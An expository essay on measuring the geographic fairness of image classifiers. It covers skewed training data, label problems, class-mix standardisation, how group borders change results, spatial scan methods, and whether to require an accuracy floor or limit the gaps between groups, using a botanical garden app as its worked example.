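Web photos rarely come with reliable location data, so *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used captions to identify the country. The researchers studied three large English-language collections that developers use to train models on images and text. For each of 20 common things, such as houses, roads and flags, they sampled up to a million captions per collection. A language model picked out any place names, looked up candidates in a geographical database and chose a country. A separate classifier removed pictures that didn't show the thing being studied.

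Of the captions that named a place, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated much more strongly with its total GDP than with its population (0.84 versus 0.26 in one collection).

The method can only locate photos whose captions name a place, and more than half don't. In the same collection, 83% of kitchen captions and 85% of living-room captions gave no location, so the figures are least reliable for the insides of homes, which make up much of Dollar Street. People may also be more likely to name a place when they are travelling. Still, the imbalance is so large that these problems are unlikely to account for it.

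More photos of a place don't guarantee more variety. Norway appears more often than Mexico, but its photos are less varied, and many show mountains or bridges.

Language is one reason for the imbalance, because developers have often built image collections by searching the web for English words. DeVries and colleagues searched the photo site Flickr for words such as "wedding" and "spices" in English and in Hindi, and got visibly different pictures. Basu and colleagues found a similar effect in captions, where South America's share was 1.8% in English but 26.4% in Spanish.

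Automatic quality filters add to the problem. Developers often use an existing CLIP model to discard web images that don't seem to match their captions. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that captions in Western languages pass such a filter more often, so Western regions make up a larger share of the remaining data. Wang and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered collections of equal size, and the models trained on filtered data did worse on tests of cultural diversity.

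These counts don't prove that the imbalance lowers accuracy. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Filter* by training otherwise identical models on three versions of one web collection. The first version kept only images with English captions. The second kept images with captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second but with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version and averaged the results, shown here in per cent.

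| Training captions | Dollar Street | Landmarks worldwide | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 48.5 | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| All languages | 48.8 | 46.2 | 66.8 |
| All languages, translated | 50.0 | 49.5 | 68.2 |

With English-only training data, accuracy on Dollar Street was 32.5 points lower for the poorest households than for the richest. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points, so the English filter accounts for about 5 of the 32.5 points. Part of the narrowing came from lower accuracy in North America and Europe, although *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) reports that translated captions raised accuracy for every income group on Dollar Street.

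The ImageNet column helps explain why the English filter lasted, since a team that chose its training data by ImageNet accuracy would have kept it. Pouget and colleagues avoided most of this trade-off by training on worldwide data first and finishing with a short round of English-only training. *Meta CLIP 2* has since introduced a method for training CLIP from scratch on worldwide data.

### When the label doesn't fit the object

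Some of the errors that a test counts are really problems with its labels, as with the pot labelled "refrigerator". Gustafson and colleagues let their annotators object to a photo's label, and the annotators did so for 2,476 photos (18.1%). The researchers then showed these photos to people in several countries. For photos labelled "toilet paper", 88.4% rejected the label, compared with 83.5% for "refrigerators" and only 10.0% for "medication".

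People from the photo's own region rejected slightly more labels than outsiders did, 49.1% against 46.8%. This is some reassurance about studies whose annotators all live in one country, such as the one by DeVries and colleagues, where outsiders might reject labels that locals would accept. It isn't conclusive, because the second round covered only photos that the South East Asian annotators had already questioned.

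If people reject about half of the labels on 18% of the photos, roughly 9% of the photos have a doubtful label. *Culture Affordance Atlas* reports a much higher average mismatch of 38% across Dollar Street's labels. The difference is probably due to its method, in which AI models named the object in each photo and another model compared that name with the label. A straw mat labelled "bed" may count as a mismatch even though its owner sleeps on it.

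The same paper tests whether describing an object's function works better than naming it. For each label, the researchers had CLIP rank all the photos twice, once by how well they matched the label and once by how well they matched a description such as "an object that provides a place to sleep". Each time, they kept as many of the top-ranked photos as there were true examples of the label. The descriptions narrowed the gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 points for SigLIP 2.

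The descriptions also made CLIP find fewer of the right photos overall, which may account for some of the narrowing. For example, describing a dishwasher as something that cleans dishes brought up photos of dishes. Combining the label with the object's function gave more convincing results, because CLIP then found more of the right photos from poorer homes and only slightly fewer from richer ones. At least part of the income gap therefore depends on the words the tester gives the model.

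### How class mix alone creates a gap

Suppose the garden tries a new classifier. In every section, it correctly names 98% of the flowers from easy species and 80% of those from hard ones. In section A, 90% of visitors' photos show easy species. In section B, only 40% do. The group accuracies are

section A: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.962

section B: 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.872.

Accuracy in section B is below the floor of 0.9, although the classifier is as accurate there as in section A on each species. The 9-point gap between the sections equals the difference in their shares of photos showing easy species (0.50) times the difference in accuracy between easy and hard species (0.18). With this classifier, a section reaches the floor only if at least 56% of its photos show easy species.

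Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call this situation label shift. The classes occur in different proportions, but examples of a given class look the same from group to group. For models that choose between two labels, they show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across such groups. The differences disappear within each class, as long as the model doesn't use the group as an input. A flower app that used the visitor's position to rule out species would break that condition.

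Class mix seems to explain some of the accuracy gap between real places, but not most of it. Kalluri and colleagues made a balanced version of their collection, with about 200 to 300 photos per category. The US-trained network's drop in accuracy on Asian photos shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 points for objects. These reductions only roughly measure the effect of class mix, because balancing also removed about a quarter of the categories. For objects, almost all of the narrowing came from lower accuracy on US photos.

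Class mix also can't explain a gap within a single class. In the GeoDE tests, CLIP was much worse at recognising stoves in East Asia than in the Americas. Something about the stoves, their surroundings or the photos must differ.

### Comparing places on the same class mix

A tester can remove the effect of class mix by calculating what each section's accuracy would be if all sections had the same mix. This is direct standardisation, which demographers use to compare death rates between populations with different age structures. Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighted evaluations of this kind alongside the ordinary group results.

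Write a_gc for the accuracy on class c in group g, m_gc for that class's share of the group's photos, and s_c for its share in the common mix. Then

raw accuracy of group g = Σ m_gc × a_gc

standardised accuracy of group g = Σ s_c × a_gc,

where the sums run over the classes. The tester still measures accuracy separately in each section and changes only the weights. The table uses a common mix of 70% easy and 30% hard species, and adds a section C where the classifier does worse on both.

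| Section | Share of easy species | Accuracy on easy | Accuracy on hard | Raw accuracy | Standardised accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.962 | 0.926 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.872 | 0.926 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.907 | 0.861 |

Raw accuracy measures how often visitors get the right name. In section B they get a wrong name for about 13% of their photos, and the difficulty of the flowers there doesn't change that. If the accuracy floor is a promise to visitors, section C meets it and section B does not.

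Standardised accuracy shows whether something about the place other than its class mix makes recognition harder. Standardising reverses the order of B and C here. Section B has no problem of its own, so the developer should improve the classifier on hard species everywhere. In section C, the same species are harder to recognise than elsewhere, so the developer should check the light, the backgrounds, how visitors take photos, and the labels. A team that saw only the raw figures would miss the problem in section C, because the many easy flowers there raise its raw accuracy.

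The standardised figure depends on the common mix. With 50% easy species instead of 70%, sections A and B would both score 0.89 and section C 0.815. The mix of the whole garden is a natural choice, but testers should state which mix they used. They also need photos of every species from every section. If orchids grow only in the glasshouse, testers can't tell by reweighting whether the orchids or the glasshouse cause the errors. They have to leave such species out of the comparison or photograph them somewhere else.

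Standardising by species can also miss differences within a species. *Can domain adaptation make object recognition work for everyone?* (2022) describes this as subpopulation shift, in which a class contains different kinds of thing in different places. Two sections might have the same share of roses, but mostly open blooms in one and mostly buds in the other. Standardised accuracy would still differ between them, even if the classifier did equally well on buds in both. Splitting roses into blooms and buds would solve that, but would leave fewer photos for estimating each accuracy.

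## How should places be divided into groups?

A tester should group places by differences that could affect the classifier or the people who rely on it. The tester should set the group borders before seeing any results, because the same classifier, tested on the same photos, can meet a minimum accuracy for every group under one set of borders and miss it under another.

### Choosing the unit

A photo from the glasshouse also comes from a particular garden, city, country and region of the world, and a tester could group it at any of these scales. Large groups are easy to fill with photos, but their scores average over very different places. GeoDE treats Africa as one group, and a classifier could do much worse in a single African country than its average for the continent, just as it does worse in the glasshouse than in the garden as a whole.

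Administrative areas are useful because somebody is usually responsible for each one, but their borders may have little to do with how photos look. Grid cells cover a map evenly and require no local knowledge, but one cell may contain half the glasshouse and a strip of the rose garden. Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, point out that researchers choose grid cells because their borders have no connection with politics. That also leaves no theoretical basis for preferring one grid to another.

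Their main advice is to pick the unit at which the suspected cause operates. If a theory links homicides in Mexico to whether the same party governs a municipality and its state, the municipality is the right unit. With X-rays, the suspected causes are equipment and routines, which differ between hospitals, so grouping by hospital is better than grouping by the patient's postcode. Lee and colleagues warn that using units smaller than the one at which the cause operates makes it easier to find effects that don't exist.

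Sometimes place matters only because of something that goes with it, such as income, urban or rural surroundings, being indoors, or the device people use. If the problem in the glasshouse is the light, "under glass" and "open air" may be more useful groups than the garden's named sections, and they could also be used in another garden. Grouping by device would add little in the garden, where visitors borrow the handhelds on site, but it would make sense for the Algiers tree photos, which came from more than 40 models of phone or camera.

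Location can also be a proxy for personal traits that nobody recorded. Saxena, Horn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Spatial Fairness* that decision systems for mortgages and insurance treat location as a neutral attribute, although it correlates with race and national origin. Dividing places by geography may therefore also divide people by social group.

Whatever the unit, a group is worth testing if poor accuracy there could harm someone or defeat the product's purpose. The tester must also be able to assign photos to the group before running the classifier. "Photos that confuse the classifier" is not a useful group, because its accuracy is low by definition. A group should contain the same kinds of things from one test to the next. If gardeners replant a flower bed with different flowers every spring, its scores from different years may not be comparable. Finally, the group needs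 enough photos to tell good accuracy from bad, and these are often hardest to get for the places that most need testing.

### How borders change the result

Suppose a square piece of the garden has four equal plots, with 100 test photos from each. The classifier's accuracies are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Bottom | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The tester could combine the plots in several ways before applying a floor of 0.9.

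| Groups | Group accuracies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rows | 0.90 and 0.90 | Pass |
| Two columns | 0.90 and 0.90 | Pass |
| Two diagonals | 0.98 and 0.82 | Fail |
| Four single plots | 0.98, 0.82, 0.82 and 0.98 | Fail |

Results for areas depend on how the areas are drawn. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. UCGIS's *Problems of Scale and Zoning*, an entry in a reference work on geographic information science, distinguishes two ways of changing the areas. Splitting the rows into single plots changes the scale, while regrouping the plots from rows into diagonals changes the zoning, because the number of groups stays the same and only the borders change. The diagonals would be the obvious groups if tall trees shaded the two plots with low accuracy, even though they look contrived on a map.

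The problem affects even simple averages. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) gives the non-white share of the population of Washington, D.C., as 69% for the whole city, 72% by census tract and 56% by zip code. The figures probably differ because a plain average over areas gives a nearly empty zip code as much weight as a crowded one.

Redrawing borders can also change statistical relationships. Lee and colleagues redrew the borders on a simulated map and repeated the same regression. When the data were unevenly distributed, 28 of 80 comparisons differed in whether a relationship was statistically significant. They differed only in significance, so some of these differences may come from results that barely crossed the threshold.

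An accuracy floor is more predictable than a regression when a tester merges two groups, because the merged group's accuracy is a weighted average of theirs and can't be lower than the worse of the two. If every plot truly reaches 0.9, every row, column and diagonal does too. The reverse isn't true, as the rows show. This is a reason to test the smallest groups that the tester can measure well. Testing small groups doesn't protect against borders that cut through a plot, since a plot with an accuracy of 0.92 may still have a corner where accuracy is low.

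The choice of borders also lets developers cheat or fool themselves. A developer who has seen the results for the four plots can report them by row and claim a pass. Recording the groups along with the threshold, for instance on MLTE's Negotiation Card, makes this harder.

### Testing many borders at once

Some maps, such as satellite images of farmland, have no natural sections. In *Fairness by "Where"*, Xie, He and colleagues (2022) propose testing such maps with many grids instead of one. They divide the map into grids with every combination of row and column counts up to a limit, calculate how much accuracy varies between the cells of each grid, and look at the whole distribution of results. A grid that happens to hide a problem then shows up as an outlier.

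A summary of that distribution can still hide the problem. The variance between groups is 0 when the four plots are grouped by row, 0 when they are grouped by column, and 0.0064 when each plot is its own group, which averages 0.0021. That average doesn't show that two plots are 8 points below the floor. The diagonals are missing entirely, because no rectangular grid produces them.

Xie and colleagues also used the method to train a network that identified crops across about 6,700 square kilometres of California's Central Valley. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of the network's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. Further training to even out the scores across 24 grids reduced the average deviation between cells from about 5.7 to 4.6 points, while overall F1 stayed at 0.57.

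How much fairness under one set of borders carries over to others depends heavily on the score. Training on a single grid of four strips reduced the total deviation across the 24 grids by only 2%, compared with 21% for the full method. That suggests fairness didn't carry over. But with unweighted F1, which presumably counts rare and common crops equally, training on single grids reduced the deviation by 24% and 31%, compared with 39% for the full method.

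The method has a more serious weakness when photos are unevenly spread, as Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2023) show in *Auditing for Spatial Fairness*. They made two artificial data sets of 10,000 outcomes each. In one, every outcome had the same chance of being positive, but the locations clustered as real addresses do. In the other, the locations were evenly spread, and the left half had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. The average variance was 0.0522 for the fair data and 0.0431 for the unfair data, so the fair data scored as less fair. This happened because the fair data had many cells with only a few outcomes, and the share of positive outcomes in such cells varies a lot by chance.

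Their alternative is a spatial scan statistic, a method that epidemiologists use to find clusters of disease. Adapted to a classifier's accuracy, it works like this:

1. List the regions to examine, such as grid cells or squares of many sizes.
2. For each region, calculate how much better the results fit two accuracies, one inside the region and one outside, than a single accuracy everywhere.
3. Keep the highest of these scores.
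4. Simulate many fair worlds. Leave the photos where they are, but mark each one right or wrong at random, using the overall accuracy as the chance of being right. Scan every simulated world and keep its highest score.
5. If the real score is higher than nearly all the simulated ones, conclude that accuracy varies with place, and start by looking at the region that produced it.

Comparing the highest scores allows for the fact that the tester has searched many regions and would find something odd in one of them by luck. (One sentence in the paper states the decision rule backwards, but the experiments apply it correctly.)

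The score in step 2 is a log-likelihood ratio. For a set of n photos with k right answers, write

L(k, n) = k ln(k/n) + (n − k) ln(1 − k/n).

The score of a region is L for the photos inside it, plus L for those outside, minus L for all photos. For the four plots, a row scores 0, a single plot with an accuracy of 0.82 scores 4.2, and the two such plots together score 16.1. The scan can therefore find only patterns that fit the regions on its list. A single plot with an accuracy of 0.98 scores 6.2, higher than a single plot with an accuracy of 0.82, because the score rises with differences in either direction. A tester with an accuracy floor should consider only regions where accuracy is unusually low.

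Sacharidis and colleagues tried both methods on 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America, 62% of them approvals. On a grid of 5,000 cells, the scan picked out 59. The strongest was in northern California, with nearly 8,000 decisions and an approval rate of 84%. The cells that contributed most to the average variance had at most five applications, all refused. Five refusals in a row have a probability of only 0.008, but a few such cells are to be expected in a grid this large.

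Their second data set is closer to a test of accuracy. A model that classified crimes in Los Angeles recognised 58% of the serious crimes overall, but only 51% of the almost 3,000 in one Hollywood cell.

A scan doesn't show what caused the differences it finds. In the simulated fair worlds, errors fall at random across the map, but real errors also cluster for ordinary reasons, such as hard-to-classify species growing together. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) examines this problem for decisions about people and reports that 15.9% of fair systems are flagged when legitimate clustering is ignored. Testers of a flower classifier could allow for differences in species mix by giving each simulated photo the overall accuracy for its species instead of using one accuracy for all photos.

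Detecting a problem is also easier than locating it. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, extended the scan to people who regularly spend time in several places. They added unfair treatment of varying strength to artificial data, using 1,000 data sets for each strength, and pooled the findings from grids with cells between 50 and 1,000 metres wide.

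| Strength of planted unfairness | Data sets where the scan detected it | Share of affected people found | Share of flagged people truly affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 45.1% | 67.1% | 59.5% |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 99.3% | 6.5% |

When unfairness was strong, the scan always detected it, but more than nine in ten of the people it flagged had been treated like everyone else. Large cells that only touch an affected area also start to look suspicious. Lettich and colleagues therefore suggest starting with coarse grids and moving to finer ones only if the finer grids consistently narrow down the same areas. They say using many grids reduces the border problem but doesn't remove it.

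GeoBS, a set of scores with a Python package, describes the shape of the unevenness. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBs*, take the photos within some distance of a point and divide that region into patches, which may be squares, rings or sectors. Rings reveal accuracy that changes with distance from the point, and sectors reveal accuracy that changes with direction. The score for the region is

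Σ (n_k / n) × D(region, patch k),

where n_k is the number of photos in patch k and n the number in the region. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the mix of right and wrong answers in the patch is from the mix in the region. It is 0 if the two are the same.

Rings centred on the four plots score 0, because each ring covers equal parts of all four. Sectors that match the plots score 0.055, and the two good plots account for 77% of that. Like the scan, the score measures unevenness, so a classifier that is equally poor everywhere gets a very good score. On one set of satellite images, a model with 56.5% accuracy had a grid score of 0.02, while another with 97.4% accuracy had a worse score of 0.25.

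The results also depend on the chosen radius and patch size, so part of the border problem remains. The researchers aimed for at least 100 photos in each region, which rules out places with few photos. They also dropped regions where every answer was right or every answer was wrong, because the score can become infinite there, so the results would omit a place where the classifier always fails.

None of these methods can replace an accuracy floor for groups chosen in advance. They are better suited to searching for places the tester hadn't thought of. After finding one, the tester should collect new photos there and test it as its own group, because the photos used to find it probably exaggerate the problem.

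### Finding out where a photo was taken

Many phones save GPS coordinates in the photo file. These are usually accurate to within several metres outdoors and less reliable indoors or under dense trees, so they are enough to identify a country but not always a section of a garden. Many photos lack coordinates because the user switched them off or a website removed them. If this happens more often in some places than in others, a test that uses only photos with coordinates will be unrepresentative.

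Site records are often better. A camera trap stays where the researchers put it, and a hospital records which X-rays it took. Site records can be wrong if someone moves a camera without updating them, or if one hospital stores images from several clinics. A contributor's country is weaker evidence because it shows where a person lives or registered an account, so a tourist's holiday photos would be put in the wrong group.

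Such errors distort the results for small groups most. Of every 10,000 photos in the four-section garden, 5,000 come from the rose garden and 500 from the glasshouse. If the records wrongly place 2% of the rose garden's photos in the glasshouse, the glasshouse group gains 100 photos, of which the classifier gets 95 right. The group's measured accuracy rises from 0.70 to (350 + 95) / 600 = 0.74, while the rose garden's doesn't change.

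If a photo's location wasn't recorded, the tester can try to infer it from the caption or the picture. Captions work better for some kinds of photos than others. When Basu and colleagues used them to identify countries, most kitchen and living-room photos dropped out because their captions named no place. A model that guesses the country from the picture was probably trained on web photos that show the United States and Europe far more often than Africa, so it is likely to make more mistakes on African photos.

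Those mistakes may also follow stereotypes. If the model assigns a modern kitchen in Nairobi to Europe, the photos left in the Kenyan group will be the ones that fit the stereotype. The group's accuracy is then measured on those photos rather than on Kenyan kitchens in general, which may make the gap look larger than it is. Inferred locations are therefore acceptable for a rough first look, but a poor basis for a pass-or-fail decision.

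Accurate locations reduce privacy. The coordinates of a kitchen photo give somebody's home address, and a series of photos from one phone can reveal a routine. Lettich and colleagues give the example of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship and a discount supermarket, a pattern that can indicate religion and income. A tester who has fixed the groups in advance can store only the name of each photo's group and delete the coordinates.

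The methods that try many borders need finer locations than that, though not always exact ones. In the mortgage data, Sacharidis and colleagues knew only each applicant's census tract and used the tract's centre as the applicant's location. That was enough to find differences between large areas.

### Crossing place with income

When two traits are correlated, as region and income are in Dollar Street, a tester may want to separate them by making a group for every combination. This multiplies the number of groups and leaves some of them empty. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, counted the households photographed for one version of the collection.

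| Region | Low income ($27–90) | Medium income ($93–1,700) | High income ($1,700–10,000) | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 37 | 23 | 3 | 63 |
| Americas | 5 | 26 | 13 | 44 |
| Asia | 20 | 111 | 17 | 148 |
| Europe | 0 | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| All | 62 | 177 | 50 | 289 |

This version has 15,222 different photos for 12 groups, but photos from one home resemble each other, so Goyal and colleagues calculated accuracy for each household first and then averaged over households. The result for high-income Africa is therefore based on three households. A published figure for that group would be unreliable and would come close to describing identifiable homes.

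Income bands should let a tester compare African and European homes with similar incomes, but only the medium band has more than three homes from each continent. Incomes in that band range from $93 to $1,700, so its African homes may still be much poorer than its European ones. Narrower bands would make the incomes more similar but leave fewer homes in each group.

Grouping by country works even less well. The 289 households come from 54 countries, and Goyal and colleagues chose not to report countries separately because most have too few homes for a meaningful margin of error. Crossing the 54 countries with three income bands would make 162 groups, with an average of fewer than two households each.

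A tester can merge groups that have few photos, though this hides differences within the merged groups, or collect more photos. Some groups may stay empty whatever the tester does. A program that takes the lowest accuracy over all groups will usually skip a group with no photos, so a classifier could pass for low-income homes in Europe without being tested on any. The results should list such groups as untested.

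## What accuracy should every group have to reach?

No single minimum accuracy suits every classifier. For most classifiers, though, a minimum accuracy for every group is a better pass condition than a limit on the differences between groups, because a team can shrink the differences by making the classifier worse. The right minimum depends on how much harm a wrong label does, how well people do without the classifier, the best accuracy anyone can achieve on the hardest group, and which answers the tester counts as right.

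### Four demands compared

Write max a and min a for the highest and lowest group accuracy. A tester could make any of these demands:

- An accuracy floor: min a ≥ f.
- A maximum gap: max a − min a ≤ d.
- A maximum ratio: max a ÷ min a ≤ r.
- The best possible worst-group accuracy: of all the classifiers available, use the one with the highest min a.

A tester can check a single classifier against an accuracy floor for every group, or against a limit on the gap or ratio between groups' accuracies. To check whether it achieves the best worst-group accuracy, the tester must compare it with feasible alternatives. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) makes this point about goals of this kind.

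Suppose the garden can choose among four classifiers. It already has "Current", and the other three are hypothetical examples to show where the demands conflict.

| Classifier | Rose garden | Meadow | Woodland | Glasshouse | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.924 |
| Strong | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.974 |
| Even | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.878 |
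| Flat | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.700 |

With a floor of 0.9, a maximum gap of 0.05 and a maximum ratio of 1.1, the results are as follows.

| Classifier | Floor | Gap | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | Fail (0.70) | Fail (0.25) | Fail (1.36) |
| Strong | Pass (0.91) | Fail (0.08) | Pass (1.09) |
| Even | Fail (0.86) | Pass (0.02) | Pass (1.02) |
| Flat | Fail (0.70) | Pass (0.00) | Pass (1.00) |

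Strong fails the gap limit even though it is more accurate than every other classifier in every section, while Flat passes despite getting three flowers in ten wrong everywhere. Choosing the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy would select Strong. But if Strong were too large for the garden's handhelds, the same rule would select Even, which fails the floor.

The ratio also depends on whether the tester divides accuracies or error rates. Current gets 30% wrong in the glasshouse and 5% in the rose garden, a ratio of 6. Strong gets 9% and 1% wrong, a ratio of 9. The ratio of error rates therefore makes Strong look less fair than Current, even though Strong is more accurate everywhere.

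Such disagreements also arise with real classifiers. In the tests by Mahbub and Biswas, the better models improved most on photos from richer homes, so a gap limit would count against them, although a floor would favour them.

Worst-group accuracy becomes unstable when there are many small groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) notes that adding groups can only lower it, and that one very hard group can pull it down. It suggests averaging the three worst groups instead. With eight groups, choosing between models by that average almost always gave fairer results. The average is less suitable as a pass condition for a garden with four sections. If accuracy were 0.73 in the glasshouse and 0.99 in each of the other sections, the three worst would average 0.903, which could hide the glasshouse's poor result.

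### Equality or enough?

These demands reflect an old dispute about how to distribute benefits. Egalitarians think equality is valuable in itself. Sufficientarians think everyone should have enough, and that differences above that level don't matter. A third view, maximin, favours whatever makes the worst-off as well off as possible. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) turns all three views into criteria for groups. Limiting the gap or ratio between groups' accuracies is egalitarian, setting a minimum accuracy for every group is sufficientarian, and making the lowest group accuracy as high as possible is maximin.

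Hertweck and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but there are only forty units. If the medicine is shared equally, everyone gets four units and dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

Equality has a related problem even when nothing is scarce, because it can be achieved by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) illustrates it with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its developers first relabel as high-risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain. This catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which at some point become unacceptable. If a gap remains,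 the developers can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low-risk, but this leaves more white patients untreated and helps no Black patients.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found levelling down in the standard examples of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Both narrowed the gap between groups partly by lowering the better-off group's results. Readers of a typical fairness report wouldn't notice this, because the report gives the gap but not each group's results.

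The results for image classifiers are worse. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested published fairness methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photos, with men and women as the groups. On average over 13 labels, every one of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one it was supposed to help. The researchers explain that a large network labels nearly all its training photos correctly, so the two groups' accuracy hardly differs on those photos, leaving little for the methods to correct. The gap appears only on new photos, which the methods don't use. Many of the methods seem to narrow the gap simply by making the classifier less accurate.

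These results come from faces rather than places, and Zietlow and colleagues were comparing the other methods with one of their own. Russell is also an author of both papers. But the basic point doesn't depend on experiments, because Flat passes any gap limit.

The garden's requirements combine the two ideas. *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), which sets out the garden scenario, sets a minimum accuracy of 0.9 for each section and requires the classifier to identify blurry photos at the same rate as sharp ones. A developer could meet the blur requirement by making the classifier worse on sharp photos.

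Egalitarians can reply that few of them value equality alone, as Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge, and that an egalitarian who also cared about welfare would reject Flat. They can also reply that differences in accuracy can do harm when people compete. If an online marketplace uses a classifier to sort sellers' photos, sellers whose goods it mislabels lose customers to the others, even if its accuracy is high everywhere.

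Levelling down can be a useful form of pressure. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise hold back a classifier until it works acceptably for every group.

The floor has its own weakness, because it permits any difference in accuracy above it. A classifier with an accuracy of 1.00 in the rose garden and 0.90 in the glasshouse passes, although all its mistakes are in the glasshouse. Hertweck and colleagues say this is fine if 90% really is sufficient, but that anyone who thinks the difference is unjust should demand equality. They think people can reasonably disagree. It is hard to see who is wronged in a garden, but a difference between two hospitals is much harder to dismiss, especially if the classifier is more accurate at the one with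 richer patients.

A sensible compromise is to pass a classifier if every group reaches the minimum accuracy, and to publish each group's accuracy alongside that minimum. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept accuracy gaps between groups as a warning sign, but object to using them to choose a classifier.

### The case for sufficiency

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness should mean everyone has enough. They focus on intersectional groups, such as women of a particular ethnic background, which are often small. They call a model "fair up to c" if, allowing for uncertainty in the data, every group's accuracy is plausibly at least c. If the accuracies in the garden's table were known exactly, the current classifier would be fair up to 0.70.

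One advantage of a minimum accuracy is that improving the classifier can never make it look less fair, as it can under a limit on the gap between groups. For example, raising accuracy in the rose garden from 0.95 to 0.97 widens the gap from 0.25 to 0.27, even though accuracy hasn't fallen for any group.

The standard is also the same for small groups as for large ones. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast this with an earlier proposal by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies the difference between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy by the group's share. For the glasshouse, that gives 0.05 × (0.924 − 0.70) = 0.011, which would pass a limit of 0.02. With a limit of 0.05, the glasshouse would pass even if the classifier got every photo there wrong. This is a serious flaw because small groups often include the people a fairness test is meant to protect.

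However, a floor on a group's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that each person in the group gets enough accuracy. Hertweck and colleagues show that a group with a higher average can have fewer people who get enough. Suppose the minimum is 90% correct, both for each visitor and for a section's average. In one section, half the visitors get the right name every time and half get it 80% of the time. The section averages 90% and passes, although half its visitors are below the minimum. In another section, 95% of visitors get the right name 91% of the time and the rest get it 60% of the time. That section averages 89.45% and fails, although 95% of its visitors are above the minimum.

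If the tester knows which photos come from the same person, the share of people whose photos are classified correctly often enough is a better measure than group accuracy. Usually the tester doesn't know this and must use group accuracy.

### Where could 0.9 come from?

Brower-Sinning and colleagues give no reason for the garden's floor of 0.9. An illustration doesn't need one, but a real team should be able to justify its number. Himmelreich and colleagues don't say how to choose c either.

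The cost of an error gives a lower limit. Suppose a right name is worth b to a visitor, a wrong name does harm h, and having no app is worth nothing. At accuracy a, the app is worth a × b − (1 − a) × h per photo, which is positive only if

a > h / (b + h).

If a wrong name is as bad as a right one is good, the app breaks even at an accuracy of 0.5. A break-even point of 0.9 means that a wrong name is nine times as bad as a right one is good, which seems too pessimistic for an app used on an afternoon walk. If visitors might eat what they identify, an error could easily be a thousand times as bad, and then even 0.99 is too low. The floor should be above the break-even point, since an app that only breaks even isn't much use.

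The harm an error causes depends on the classifier and on how it is used. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of face recognition. When police use it to search a crowd for wanted people, a false match can lead to an unjustified arrest. When a government uses it to check that migrants are complying with their visas, a missed match can contribute to a deportation.

People may also do well without the app. If visitors to a glasshouse correctly name 80% of the flowers by reading name plates, an app with an accuracy of 0.70 does worse than they do. The same app is a big help if there are no plates and visitors recognise only 20%.

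The accuracy floor for each place should not depend on how well people there can do unaided. Otherwise, a clinic without a specialist would get a low floor because its patients are already badly served, which would violate Himmelreich and colleagues' first requirement, that the standard must not be lower for disadvantaged groups. But a uniform floor can hurt the same patients. If the operator switches the classifier off when it fails, the patients lose whatever help it gave, which is another form of levelling down. The operator should decide how to respond in that place, such as by collecting more training photos or having a person check the labels, rather than withdrawing the classifier automatically.

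Achievable accuracy varies greatly between tasks. Wang and colleagues fitted curves to their models' error rates to estimate how much error would remain after unlimited training. For their largest model and data set, the error rate was 4.8% on GeoDE, with an estimated limit of 3.5%, and 47.4% on Dollar Street, with an estimated limit of 44.1%. If those curves are right, average accuracy on Dollar Street would level off at about 56%, and more training of the same kind would not bring accuracy for the poorest households close to 0.9.

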